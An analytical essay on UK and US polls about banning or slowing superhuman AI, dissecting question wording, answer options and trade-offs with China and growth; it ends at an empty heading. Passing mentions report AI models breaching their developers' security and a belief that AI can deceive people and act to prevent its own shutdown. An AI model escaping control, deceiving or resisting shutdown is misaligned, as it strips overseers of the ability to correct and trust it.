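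## Polls on banning or delaying superhuman AI

Majorities in Britain and the United States oppose building superhuman AI, at least until it is shown to be safe. In January 2025, 60% of British adults supported a law against "smarter-than-human" AI. That autumn, 64% of Americans said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built, but fewer than half of them chose "never". Support for banning all AI research is much lower. In a 2024 survey, only 17% of British adults wanted an immediate ban.

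### The ControlAI poll

The 60% comes from an online poll of 2,344 people that YouGov ran on 16 and 17 January 2025 for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for legal limits on the most powerful AI. YouGov weighted the results to represent all UK adults. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) first reported the main results, along with a statement by 16 lawmakers calling for new AI laws. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) lists more results.

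| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Require developers to prove that systems are safe before release | 87% |
| Require the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models | 82% |
| Hold companies legally accountable for harm from AI | 82% |
| Monitor large computing clusters | 76% |
| Prohibit AI that can escape its environment | 75% |
| Make the AI Safety Institute a regulator | 74% |
| Halt the "quick development" of superintelligence | 73% |
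| License AI development | 71% |
| Prohibit AI that can improve itself | 63% |
| Prohibit smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

These percentages are difficult to interpret because neither ControlAI's summary nor Perrigo's article gives the exact wording of the questions, the answer options or the share of respondents who answered "don't know". YouGov's tables would show all three, but they are hard to find.

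How far supporters of a ban on smarter-than-human AI outnumbered opponents in YouGov's poll depends on the share of don't-knows. If the only options were "support", "oppose" and "don't know", and 10% didn't know, then 30% opposed the ban and supporters outnumbered them by two to one. If 30% didn't know, only 10% opposed it and the ratio was six to one. The 60% who supported the ban may also include both strong and lukewarm supporters, in unknown proportions.

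Some of the wording may have favoured regulation. ControlAI says respondents consistently preferred a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers" to "the current unregulated approach", but gives no figures for this comparison. If the question used those words, they made the framework sound better before respondents had considered its drawbacks.

The 73% for halting the "quick development" of superintelligence is the hardest result to interpret, because it could include both people who want no superintelligence at all and people who only want it to arrive slowly. At least 13% of respondents supported this halt but not the ban on smarter-than-human AI, and many of them may have wanted only slower progress. ControlAI adds that people favoured the halt "particularly through empowering" the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests AI models. But the 74% it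 bases this on supported making the institute a regulator, which Perrigo describes as a Labour election pledge. At the time, the institute could neither force companies to change a model nor rule that one was too dangerous to release. People may well want it to have those powers without wanting it to halt development.

Support for the three bans rises with how threatening the ability sounds. A smarter AI might cure diseases, and a self-improving one might become more useful, but it is hard to see who would gain from an AI that escapes its developers' control. At least 15% of respondents would ban AI that can escape but not AI that is smarter than humans. In January 2025, an escape was hypothetical to most people. Several companies have since disclosed security breaches by their own models, so a law against AI that "could" escape might cover models already in use, which few respondents can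 have had in mind.

ControlAI and Perrigo also describe the most popular proposal differently. ControlAI calls it a safety regime for AI development, while Perrigo describes a law requiring proof of safety before release. Perrigo's version would let a company build superhuman AI in its laboratory, which a rule about development might forbid. Under either description, at least 27% of respondents supported the safety requirement but not the ban on smarter-than-human AI.

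Perrigo also reports that just 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. Some of the other 91% were presumably unsure rather than distrustful. Later YouGov polling suggests that AI companies are still unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants, though this is a different question.

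No later poll seems to have repeated ControlAI's questions, so it is unclear whether support for a ban has grown since January 2025. The closest British comparison is Opinium's September 2026 poll for LBC, in which 18% wanted to stop development of the most powerful systems. That is far below the 60% in ControlAI's poll, but Opinium's respondents could choose a pause instead, and the most powerful systems need not be smarter than humans.

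### Public First's survey for the Center for Data Innovation

A survey for a very different sponsor, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI widely, also found that more people opposed superintelligence than supported it. Public First ran four nationally representative polls in Britain and the United States for the 2024 study. *What does the public think about AI? UK, 2024* (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) reports the British results, which date from before the prime minister called that year's general election.

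The report describes superintelligence as AI "significantly more intelligent than any human". Among British adults, 21% thought trying to create one was a good idea, 51% thought it a bad idea, and 28% gave neither answer. Sixty percent called the attempt dangerous. The 51% is in some ways better evidence than ControlAI's higher figures, because this poll's sponsor had nothing to gain from finding opposition.

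People seemed to worry more about what humans would do with a superintelligence than about it attacking them. 70% thought it would be used to create new weapons, and 38% thought it would try to destroy human civilisation. Few expected large benefits. 27% thought it likely to accelerate economic growth radically, and 16% thought it would lead to the end of war.

When Public First asked about the pace of advanced AI, 40% wanted to slow it, 35% wanted to keep roughly the current pace and 10% wanted to speed it up. So at least 11% thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a bad idea but did not choose slower development. Many of them may not have thought that current development was heading towards superintelligence; 40% of British adults said they had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to build one.

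Public First also asked about a long list of policies, and a ban on new AI research was the only one that more people called a bad idea (40%) than wanted to introduce immediately (17%). Respondents could also answer that a policy was not necessary yet but might be later, and around half were open to a research ban at some point. Only 43% neither called the ban a bad idea nor wanted it immediately, so that half must include people who wanted it immediately, and roughly a third would consider one later.

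More people were therefore open to a research ban, now or in the future, than rejected it outright. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), the press release from ITIF, the American think tank to which the sponsoring centre belongs, calls the ban the only policy that more adults opposed than supported. This is true of an immediate ban, but the release doesn't mention that many people were open to a later one.

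### Why people accept one ban and reject the other

Someone can consistently support a ban on superhuman AI and oppose one on AI research, because a research ban would cover far more, including work on medical software. Dupont, Baron and colleagues found that the most widely recognised benefits of AI were faster scientific progress and higher productivity, and a research ban would put both at risk. A ban on superhuman AI would take away nothing that people have today. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, drew a similar distinction when he told Perrigo that the public wants "systems that help them, not systems that replace them".

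The choice of answers probably explains part of the gap as well. Both British surveys asked about making companies legally responsible for harm from AI, which 82% supported in ControlAI's poll and 70% wanted now in Public First's. Both also asked about keeping track of the computing power behind advanced AI, with 76% and 63% in favour. Public First's figures are 12 and 13 points lower, and the likeliest reason is that its respondents could say "maybe later". (The polls also differed in date, panel and wording.)

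If that option had reduced support for ControlAI's ban on smarter-than-human AI by a similar amount, about 47% would have backed the ban. That is still 30 points more than the 17% who wanted an immediate ban on AI research. On this rough estimate, most of the difference between the two results comes from what each ban would cover, and the rest from the form of the question.

Legislators would find the distinction harder to draw than respondents did. Laboratories may reach superhuman AI by continuing ordinary research on larger models. If so, a law against it would have to restrict some research beforehand. In an earlier paper for Public First, Dupont (2023) suggested sorting systems by what they can do. Developers would need a licence to build AI that can complete most advanced human tasks, and the government might ban AI that can create and deploy advanced new technologies on its own. This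 scheme is compatible with both survey results, but neither survey asked people which capabilities the law should restrict.

### Preventing superintelligence in the United States

Pollsters asked Americans about preventing superintelligence more than a year before ControlAI did. In early September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, and 63% said that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox. That is a clear majority, as the margin of error is about ±2.8 points without allowing for weighting. Colson, the institute's director, told Vox he was a little surprised that the answers were so lopsided.

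It is less clear what the majority wanted to prevent. Vox describes superintelligence as a system smarter than humans and equates it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which often means AI about as capable as a person. If respondents had an equally loose idea of it, some may have been rejecting AI much less powerful than superintelligence. They may also have disagreed about whether to prevent it for ever or only for now.

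### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey gives a better idea of how many people want a permanent ban, because respondents could also choose a conditional one. The American firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October, reaching them by text message and through an online panel. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes all of them as randomly selected and gives a margin of error of ±2.2 points, not adjusted for weighting. It does not say whether the panel was opt-in.

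Unlike most polls on the subject, this one explained its terms. It defined superhuman AI as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to what "superintelligence" usually means. It also described "expert-level" AI, which can pursue complex goals by itself and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Respondents then rated several benefits and risks as reasons for or against developing each kind.

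The description of superhuman AI mentioned enormous benefits as well as extreme risks. Respondents were also told that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, but not that other researchers think superhuman AI is far off. A respondent who had never considered the subject might reasonably have concluded that it was urgent.

| Preferred approach | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
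|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" (Bryson Gillette's label) | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The figures for expert-level AI come from Bryson Gillette and from Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Transformer, a newsletter whose publisher receives donations from the institute, reports the split between "never" and "only once safe" for superhuman AI in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The accounts largely agree, but Bryson Gillette's report is inconsistent on support for going ahead with expert-level AI, which is just under one in ten in its summary and 17% in its detailed results.

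The 64% that the institute quotes most often combines people who answered "never", and so want a permanent ban, with people who answered "only once safe" and would welcome superhuman AI after the right tests. If the 60% of British adults who supported ControlAI's ban were divided in the same proportions, only about 28% of British adults would want a permanent one. This is only a guess, because the countries and questions differ, but it suggests that the British 60% should not be read as a majority for a permanent ban on superhuman AI.

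The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went much further than the data when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", according to Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. He based this on the 5% who wanted superhuman AI developed as quickly as possible, but the other 95% includes about 11% who were content with normal business processes, 16% in the "ambiguous" group and a few who gave no clear answer. The press release also equates the 5% with support for the status quo of unregulated development. "Normal business processes" sounds at least as much like the status quo, and including that group would raise the figure to 16%.

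### Are Britons unusually opposed?

*The UK leads the world in AI scepticism*, a June 2026 article by the British technology news site UKTN, reported considerable opposition to superintelligence, based on data "shared with UKTN". Its introduction does not say who collected the data. The data may have come from a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, but nothing confirms this.

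If UKTN did use that survey, the headline needs some qualification. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, the United States and Canada had the most negative views on whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil had the most positive views. Britain was therefore among the more pessimistic countries on this question, but not the most pessimistic. Its answers on superintelligence could still have been different.

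In August 2025, YouGov had found stronger British pessimism about AI's effect on job security and creative culture. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* puts Britain's net score on job security at −56, the lowest of the countries surveyed, compared with +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain. (A net score is the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones.) Britain was also the most negative on creative culture, at −25. But worry about jobs and art is weak evidence of views on superintelligence. For now, the claim that Britons are among the people most opposed to superintelligence depends on a survey that nobody outside UKTN can easily check.

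### Can people have a view on something they have barely considered?

One reason to doubt all these results is that few people may have thought about superhuman AI, so most may make up an answer when a pollster asks. There is some evidence for this. Only 31% of British adults told Public First they were confident they could explain how modern AI models work. A fifth thought that human-level AI already existed, and half thought an AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a human. Supporters of a ban on "smarter-than-human" AI may therefore have very different machines in mind. Dreksler and colleagues list the varied and shifting meaning of "AI" among the basic difficulties of research in this field.

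Answers about future AI can also change a lot with the form of the question. When Dupont had people pick likely inventions of the next 30 years from a list, 43% picked a computer program as intelligent as a human. In a separate trial poll that asked about this directly, 72% called it likely. Both polls asked for forecasts, which people may find harder to give than preferences, but a 29-point difference is a reason to treat any single percentage with caution.

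Still, people can reason about things they have never seen. Dupont asked which of several technologies were possible and how dangerous each would be if it existed. Only 17% thought a time machine was possible, yet respondents as a group recognised that one could be dangerous. A much larger share, 65%, thought an AI much more intelligent than humans was possible. Most respondents also rated familiar technologies sensibly. For example, 68% called nuclear weapons very dangerous, compared with 3% for 4G mobile networks.

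In a Bryson Gillette poll, people who knew more about AI were more likely to want superhuman AI banned or delayed, which suggests that ignorance is not the main cause of opposition. Bryson Gillette asked respondents what current AI systems can already do and grouped them by how many of 16 answers they got right. Among those with high scores, 72% said superhuman AI should never exist or should wait until it is safe, compared with 64% of the middle group and 49% of those with low scores. The 23-point gap between the top and bottom groups is far larger than sampling error would produce.

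But people scored better on the test if they believed that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, and this belief gives them more reason to fear superhuman AI. Nearly half of the high scorers were also aged 55 or over, an age group that was more cautious in general. When people rated their own knowledge, the pattern reversed. Those who wanted to go ahead with superhuman AI were more likely than others to claim advanced or expert knowledge, and 42% of them used AI tools every day. It is therefore hard to say whether learning about AI makes people more opposed to it, but the results do not support the idea that opposition comes mainly from ignorance.

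People can have a view on who should bear the burden of proof without knowing much about the technology. Few airline passengers could explain how a jet engine works, but they can reasonably expect the manufacturer to show that it is safe before they board. Similarly, someone who first heard of superintelligence from a pollster can decide whether its developers should have to prove it safe or critics should have to prove it dangerous. Distrust of the people in charge is a good reason to put the burden on developers, and only 9% of British adults trusted technology executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation.

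The Future of Life Institute's survey suggests that many Americans want evidence that superhuman AI is safe before it is developed, even if they find its promised benefits attractive. Respondents found the case for developing it about as persuasive as the case against. Between 53% and 67% called each benefit a good reason to develop it, and between 61% and 66% called each risk a good reason not to. Yet four times as many wanted to wait for safety or never develop it as wanted to go ahead, a much wider gap than one might expect if they had simply weighed the benefits against the risks.

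This reply fits the 87% of British adults who wanted developers to prove their systems safe, and the roughly three-quarters of Americans who wanted AI regulated like medicines, with extensive testing beforehand. It fits less well with the 60% who supported an outright ban, because a ban goes further than asking for proof.

The reply also doesn't specify what would count as proof. A regulator might accept a series of tests, as with a new drug, or demand a guarantee that no developer could give. Miotti told Perrigo that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe". If no one ever learns how to do that, the requirement would work as a permanent ban, but at least 27% of the people in ControlAI's poll supported the requirement without supporting a ban.

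## Questions that weigh speed against rivals, growth and safety

Pollsters usually ask about slowing AI down without mentioning any drawbacks, but some name one, such as weaker economic growth or a lead for China. In Britain, fewer people choose caution when the drawback is more serious. In one poll, 89% put safety ahead of speed when the only drawback was slower development. In another, 43% chose responsible development when it might let countries such as China take the lead, slightly more than chose speed.

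### Letting other countries take the lead

Public First's 2024 survey for the Center for Data Innovation asked British adults to choose between two policies. Dupont, Baron and colleagues report that 39% wanted the UK to stay at the technological frontier, developing AI rapidly so that it has the world's most powerful systems, while 43% wanted it to develop AI responsibly, even if that meant slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead. The other 18% didn't know. The four-point gap may be due to chance, since the margin of error on a gap like this would be about ±4 points in a sample of 2,000.

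The survey also asked about pace without mentioning rivals. About as many people wanted to slow down (40%), but far fewer wanted to speed up (10%). Most likely, people content with the current pace mostly chose the frontier when they had to pick a side. The prospect of a Chinese lead does not seem to have changed the minds of many who wanted to slow down.

Respondents also rated the arguments for the two policies about equally persuasive. Those who chose the frontier gave similar reasons in their own words, mainly economic decline, national security and China's power, while those who chose responsible development had a wider range of worries. (The British comments in the web version of the Public First report include one from a man who says the United States needs to lead. He probably belongs to the American sample.) Respondents disagreed within every party and demographic group.

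Two years later, Public First found more support for caution. In its September 2026 poll for POLITICO, 53% of adults in Britain and in Canada would rather fall behind in AI and put safety first, even if that gave other countries a technological advantage, according to Digi24. The rise from 43% to 53% in Britain may not reflect a change in opinion, because the 2024 question named China and the 2026 question, as reported, referred only to other countries, which may be easier to accept. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026), a Hungarian account of the same poll, reports that people would accept falling behind if safety could be guaranteed. The two reports cannot both be exact, since a guarantee of safety offers people much more than a promise to give it priority.

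Almost half of the Americans who voted for Donald Trump took the opposite view, that the US must not fall behind even if staying ahead means taking risks. The comparison with Britain is imperfect because it sets one party's voters against a whole country. Britain and Canada also have less to lose, since American companies build most of the frontier models. A British respondent who accepts falling behind is accepting something close to the present situation, while an American would be giving up first place.

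Some Britons see the United States as the rival that matters. Stone asked three random groups in his survey how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI. In the group that saw no mention of a rival, 53% called it extremely or very important. The figure was 55% when the question ended "before China does" and 63% when it ended with a reference to relying on American technology. With about 925 people in each group, chance could easily explain the two-point difference but not the ten-point one, even after weighting.

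Stone concludes that mentioning China polarises people. The share answering "extremely important" rose from 25% to 32%, and the share answering "not very important at all" rose from 7% to 10%. The second change is within sampling error, so the evidence for polarisation among the public as a whole is weak. The evidence is stronger for people who voted for Reform UK in 2024, among whom mentioning China raised the share who thought British AI important from 50% to 70%. Among Green voters the share fell from 39% to 31%, but probably only a few dozen of them saw each version of the question. The question was also about having British AI, which people can want without wanting anyone to build it faster.

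### What Americans say about China

American pollsters have asked about China more often, and the results depend on whether the question presents beating China as a goal or as a reason to take risks. In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute tested the argument that it is "better us than China" in five questions, and Vox reports that a majority rejected it each time. In the one question for which Vox gives figures, 67% agreed that the US should restrict how powerful AI models can become, even though American companies might fall behind China, and 14% disagreed.

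The five majorities are less convincing than they sound, because the same people answered all five questions and the same sponsor wrote them. The published example also mentions only a fairly mild downside, the risk that American companies will fall behind. Public First's British question described a more serious loss, that China might take the lead, and the result was much closer.

Later American polls by other organisations had similar results to the institute's. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation of AI even if the US might lose its lead to China. Change Research, the polling company where he works, conducted the survey in April 2026. In the Fox News poll that Balara reports, few voters chose the option of advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like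 China.

But when CBS News asked about the goal itself in September 2026, most Americans agreed that the US must develop AI faster than China. They could agree without giving anything up, just as people can when asked whether AI should be safe. Beating China seems to be a popular goal, but few people seem willing to accept danger for it.

In a June 2026 survey of US adults, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the US to be the leader in AI. Both figures look low next to the CBS result. One possible reason is that the CBS wording, "faster than China", mentioned a rival, while Pew's "leader" did not.

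Republicans put a high value on leadership in AI, but *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. The AI Policy Institute, which favours such standards, surveyed 1,007 likely voters.

### Slower progress, weaker growth

Delay is the mildest drawback of caution that a pollster can name. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of Americans thought companies should get AI right even if progress is slower, and 23% preferred faster progress with the risk of mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The wording favours the first answer, because few people would defend mistakes. Even so, 37% of millennials, roughly people in their thirties and early forties, chose speed, compared with 26% of Generation Z and 9% of baby boomers.

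The result was even more lopsided in a September 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute poll of 1,928 UK adults. Stone reports that 89% wanted safety to take priority even if development slowed down. Companies do this development, and most people would not notice if it took longer.

Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over across the UK between 16 and 22 April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Respondents read pairs of opposed statements and picked the one closer to their view, or said they didn't know. In one pair, 66% wanted close regulation of AI companies to minimise unintended harm, even if it slowed development and innovation, while 13% wanted companies to be free to develop AI as fast as possible to drive innovation, even at the risk of unintended harm. The other 21% didn't know.

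This is one of the fairer questions on the subject because both statements include a downside. But "as fast as possible" is an extreme position, so someone who wants light regulation and steady progress would have to choose between two statements that are too strong.

Support for caution was lower when the trade-off was economic. Just over half (53%) wanted to protect jobs and working conditions even if businesses adopted AI more slowly and growth was weaker, while 22% wanted to encourage adoption for the sake of growth even if some jobs were lost or changed. (In the King's report, the figure is 55% in the heading above this result but 53% in the chart.) The same share, 53%, wanted companies that replace workers with AI to pay a tax for retraining, even if that slowed adoption, while 21% opposed the tax.

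| British poll | Cost attached to caution | Chose caution | Chose speed or growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, Sept 2025 (Stone) | Slower development | 89% | not stated |
| Opinium for King's, Apr 2026 (King's College London) | Slower development and innovation | 66% | 13% |
| Opinium for King's, Apr 2026 (King's College London) | Slower adoption and weaker growth | 53% | 22% |
| Public First for POLITICO, Sept 2026 (Digi24) | Falling behind other countries | 53% | not stated |
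| Public First, 2024 (Dupont, Baron and colleagues) | Slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead | 43% | 39% |

Part of this decline comes from people who answered "don't know". The order stays the same without them, with 84% choosing caution in the King's question on regulation, 71% in its question on growth and 52% in Public First's 2024 question. The polls also differ in date and in the reason they gave for caution, so the table shows a plausible pattern rather than a measured effect. The two King's questions are the easiest to compare because the same people answered both, but one was about unintended harm and the other about jobs, and some of the difference may reflect how much people care about each.

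One reason growth attracted no more than 22% is that few people expect to share in it, and those who expect to gain nothing from faster adoption have little reason to worry about weaker growth. In the King's survey, 65% thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% thought society would share them fairly. Stone cites a June 2025 study by the Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos in which 39% of UK adults saw AI as an economic risk and 20% as an opportunity.

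Employers were far more divided on the question about growth. Among 506 senior decision-makers in British businesses, 48% put jobs first and 47% growth. However, 66% of employers favoured close regulation of AI companies, the same share as the general public. More employers than members of the public wanted companies to be free (29% against 13%), because only 5% of employers didn't know. University students were similar to employers, with 63% for close regulation and 27% for freedom.

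In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), two researchers at the university disagree about what the public wants. Elena Simperl, director of its Institute for Artificial Intelligence, says the British public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but wants the industry to do it better. Bobby Duffy, director of its Policy Institute, says the public's instinct is to move more carefully.

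Simperl has a point, because people can accept slower development for the sake of regulation without wanting it. But Duffy's description fits the results better. Simperl also says that people want these tools and want more of them, which is hard to reconcile with the 48% who would rather avoid technologies based on AI. Only 27% agreed that AI would improve their lives.

### Diffusion's six trade-offs

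Stone also used pairs of opposed statements in Diffusion's late 2025 survey, with each pair setting a protective policy against a more permissive one. On four of the six issues, respondents preferred the protective policy by between three to one and seven to one. The results for digital ID and sharing NHS data were much closer.

| Issue | Protective | Permissive | Benefit offered by the permissive statement |
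|---|---|---|---|
| Government powers to investigate and halt risky AI | 78% | 10% | Innovation without delays from bureaucracy |
| Limits on using copyrighted work to train AI | 70% | about 17% | A competitive UK in AI development |
| Dependence on American technology | about 69% | about 15% | Staying at the cutting edge |
| Tighter limits on children's use of AI | 67% | about 22% | Learning, and preparation for a digital world |
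| No national digital ID | 51% | 35% | Simpler access to public services |
| No sharing of NHS data with companies | 48% | 41% | New treatments and better care |

Stone's summary oversimplifies these questions by describing them as choices between safety and economic opportunity, in which people "pick safety every time". Only the first three issues have much to do with innovation or competitiveness, and even there the protective statement does not mention a drawback. In the first pair, respondents could choose government powers over "risky" systems without reading that innovation might suffer. The alternative was to trust leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily, and many people may have rejected it because they distrust the companies. The 78% is strong evidence that people oppose self-regulation, but weak evidence that they would accept slower progress in return for safety.

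A protective answer does not always favour going slower. Someone who thinks Britain depends too much on American technology may want British companies to build AI faster. Stone uses "protective" for all six issues, which hides this difference.

The two close results suggest that concrete benefits persuade people more than national competitiveness does. Respondents can imagine receiving better medical care, and 41% were willing to let the NHS share anonymised records with trusted researchers and companies to get it. Opponents felt more strongly, with 27% strongly against sharing and 11% strongly in favour. But personal benefit can't fully explain the results, because the permissive statement on children's use of AI also offered practical benefits and lost heavily.

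When Stone asked people in a separate question to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth, 63.5% chose the first and 27.1% the second. Neither option mentioned the pace of AI, and billionaires are unpopular whatever the subject, so the result is weak evidence of how much growth people would give up for slower development.

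### Wanting to slow down and wanting to win

Many Americans want AI to slow down and also want their country to beat China. CBS News found both views in the same sample. In the AP-NORC poll of the same month, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and slightly under half thought it extremely or very important for the government to compete with countries like China, according to the Los Angeles Times. If "slightly under half" means about 45%, at least 9% of adults held both views, and the true figure is probably much higher.

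These views are compatible up to a point, because a country can slow down and still stay ahead of its rivals. If American companies were a year ahead of Chinese ones, they could pause for six months and still be six months ahead, but with a two-year pause they would lose the lead unless Chinese companies also stopped. Whether the two wishes conflict therefore depends on the size of the lead, the length of the delay and what China does, none of which these poll questions specify.

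Some respondents may also hope to hold China back instead of speeding up AI development at home. In Public First's 2024 survey, 65% of British adults wanted an immediate ban on exporting advanced AI technology to hostile governments. Such a ban could preserve a lead over a rival, but not if the rival could build equally good systems on its own.

Most people may not have worked out how to balance safety and success. Both sound good, so people may answer each question as it comes. Questions that weigh the two against each other are more useful here, because the answers show which one people would give up.

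AP-NORC asked respondents to rate several government priorities in the same survey, which allows some comparison between them. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also rated growing the economy and limiting environmental harm highly. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate growth and competition with China highly, but majorities in both parties did so for human control and protecting workers.

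The gap of over 30 points between human control and competing with China is far too large to be sampling error. But respondents could rate every priority as extremely important, so the ratings do not show what they would sacrifice. A person might rate human control slightly higher and still oppose slowing down if it meant losing to China. When Public First asked people in Britain to choose in 2024, the result was close.

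### Slowing alone or together

A country can slow down alone or by agreement with its rivals, and it should lose much less if they slow down too. Nearly all the questions about China concern slowing down alone. In Public First's 2024 question, slowing down means letting other countries take the lead, and in the AI Policy Institute's, American models are restricted while China carries on. Someone who would slow down only if China did too has no suitable answer. In Public First's question, that person might choose the frontier option and be counted among the 39% who appear to want speed.

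None of these questions asks directly about an international agreement to slow or pause AI. The closest British evidence is about monitoring. Dupont, Baron and colleagues report that in 2024, 68% of British adults wanted governments to immediately create an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety and security, and 61% wanted regular global conferences on the technology's progress. If the same people answered the question about China, at least 7% wanted both the organisation and a place at the frontier. These two views are compatible, because an organisation that only monitors AI would not have to slow anyone down.

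Americans were much more divided when Fox News asked voters on 15–18 May 2026 whether the US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Fox News (2026) reports that 51% favoured coordination and 49% favoured independence. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans favoured independence. Voters aged 65 and over preferred coordination by nine points, while those under 30 were almost evenly split.

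The difference between 68% in Britain and 51% in the US may be due as much to how the questions were asked as to differences between the countries. Public First included an organisation in a long list of policies, with no opposing option. Fox News made people choose between coordination and independence, and independence appeals to many voters for reasons unrelated to AI. Coordination could also mean many things, from sharing test results to jointly limiting the size of models.

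This leaves a gap in the evidence, because many people who want AI to slow down, including Lifland and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", are asking for an international effort. Most people who would accept slowing down alone would presumably also accept it if rivals did the same, so support for a joint slowdown in Britain may be higher than the 53% who would accept falling behind. That support could drop if a pollster pointed out that China might agree to slow down and then secretly carry on.

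## How question wording changes the answers

In the few experiments on the subject, rewording a question about pausing AI changed the result by only about three points. Results vary much more between polls that name different kinds of AI or offer different answer options, but those polls usually differ in other ways too. Most of the controlled evidence is American and from 2023. No pollster appears to have randomly assigned British adults to different wordings of a question about a pause or a ban.

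### Agreeing with both sides

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, because agreeing takes less effort or feels more polite. They count as supporters of slowing AI down if the statement is that the government should do so, and as opponents if the statement is that it should not. A pollster can estimate the effect of this acquiescence by asking for agreement with both statements.

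The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by an American research group called the Sentience Institute, questioned 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. It included the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and a second version that replaced "support" with "oppose". Among people who gave an opinion, 71% agreed with the first version and 37% agreed with the second (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*).

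The two figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of people must have agreed with both statements, assuming that roughly the same people had an opinion on each. At most 63%, then, consistently supported the regulation. But consistent supporters still outnumbered consistent opponents by 34 points, however many people agreed with both, because each of those people is counted in both totals.

If acquiescence raised agreement with both statements equally, it added about four points to each figure, and the corrected result would be 67% in favour and 33% against. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports average answers of 4.90 for the statement of support and 3.40 for the statement of opposition, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). If everyone had answered consistently, the averages would have added up to 8. They add up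 to 8.30, so each was only about 0.15 too high.

This estimate is rough because someone could sincerely support light rules and oppose heavy ones, or misread the one word that differs. Still, an error of about four points would not overturn most of the majorities in polls on the pace of AI.

In AIMS, 63% of respondents also supported banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. Support for these much stronger measures was only seven or eight points lower than for slowing down. AIMS respondents could agree with every restriction on the list, but Opinium asked British adults in September 2026 to choose between answers to a single question, and just 18% wanted to stop developing the most powerful AI.

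The AIMS survey included one question of that kind, about the pace of AI development. Of those surveyed, 49% said it was too fast, 30% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were not sure. The 49% is well below the 71% who supported regulation to slow development down, but part of the gap arises because the 71% excludes people with no opinion. If 15% of people had no opinion on the regulation, for example, the 71% would be only 60% of the whole sample.

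Asking people whether they agree with a statement can also make the public look keen on AI. For *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) has asked 11 Americans a day since April 2024 how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". On a scale from −3 to +3, the average was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the 30 days to 31 May 2026. So Americans on average still mildly agreed with further development in May 2026, when YouGov found 71% of them saying AI was moving too fast. Both results can be right, since a person may want AI to develop further but more slowly. People's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content may also have raised Jones's averages.

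### Arguments and introductions

Pollsters often introduce a question with an argument or a list of supporters. In April 2023, YouGov tested whether such introductions changed Americans' answers about the pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter had just proposed. It randomly divided respondents into three groups.

- One group simply read the question of whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 58% did.
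- Another group first read the case for a pause, and 61% supported it.
- The remaining group read the cases for and against, and 60% supported it.

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If YouGov split a sample of 1,000 three ways, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about ±7 points.

One version of the AIMS survey's pause question gave Americans only the critics' argument against a pause, quoting their claim that AI research could "create enormous social and economic benefits". Another version told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter calling for one, and quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report that 65.9% supported a pause after reading only the critics' argument, compared with 69.1% after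 reading the letter's.

The effects may have been this small because the proposal was mild. Six months is a short time, and "some kinds of AI development" might not include anything the respondent uses. Arguments might matter more for a permanent ban, which has more obvious drawbacks.

### Rethink Priorities' pause question

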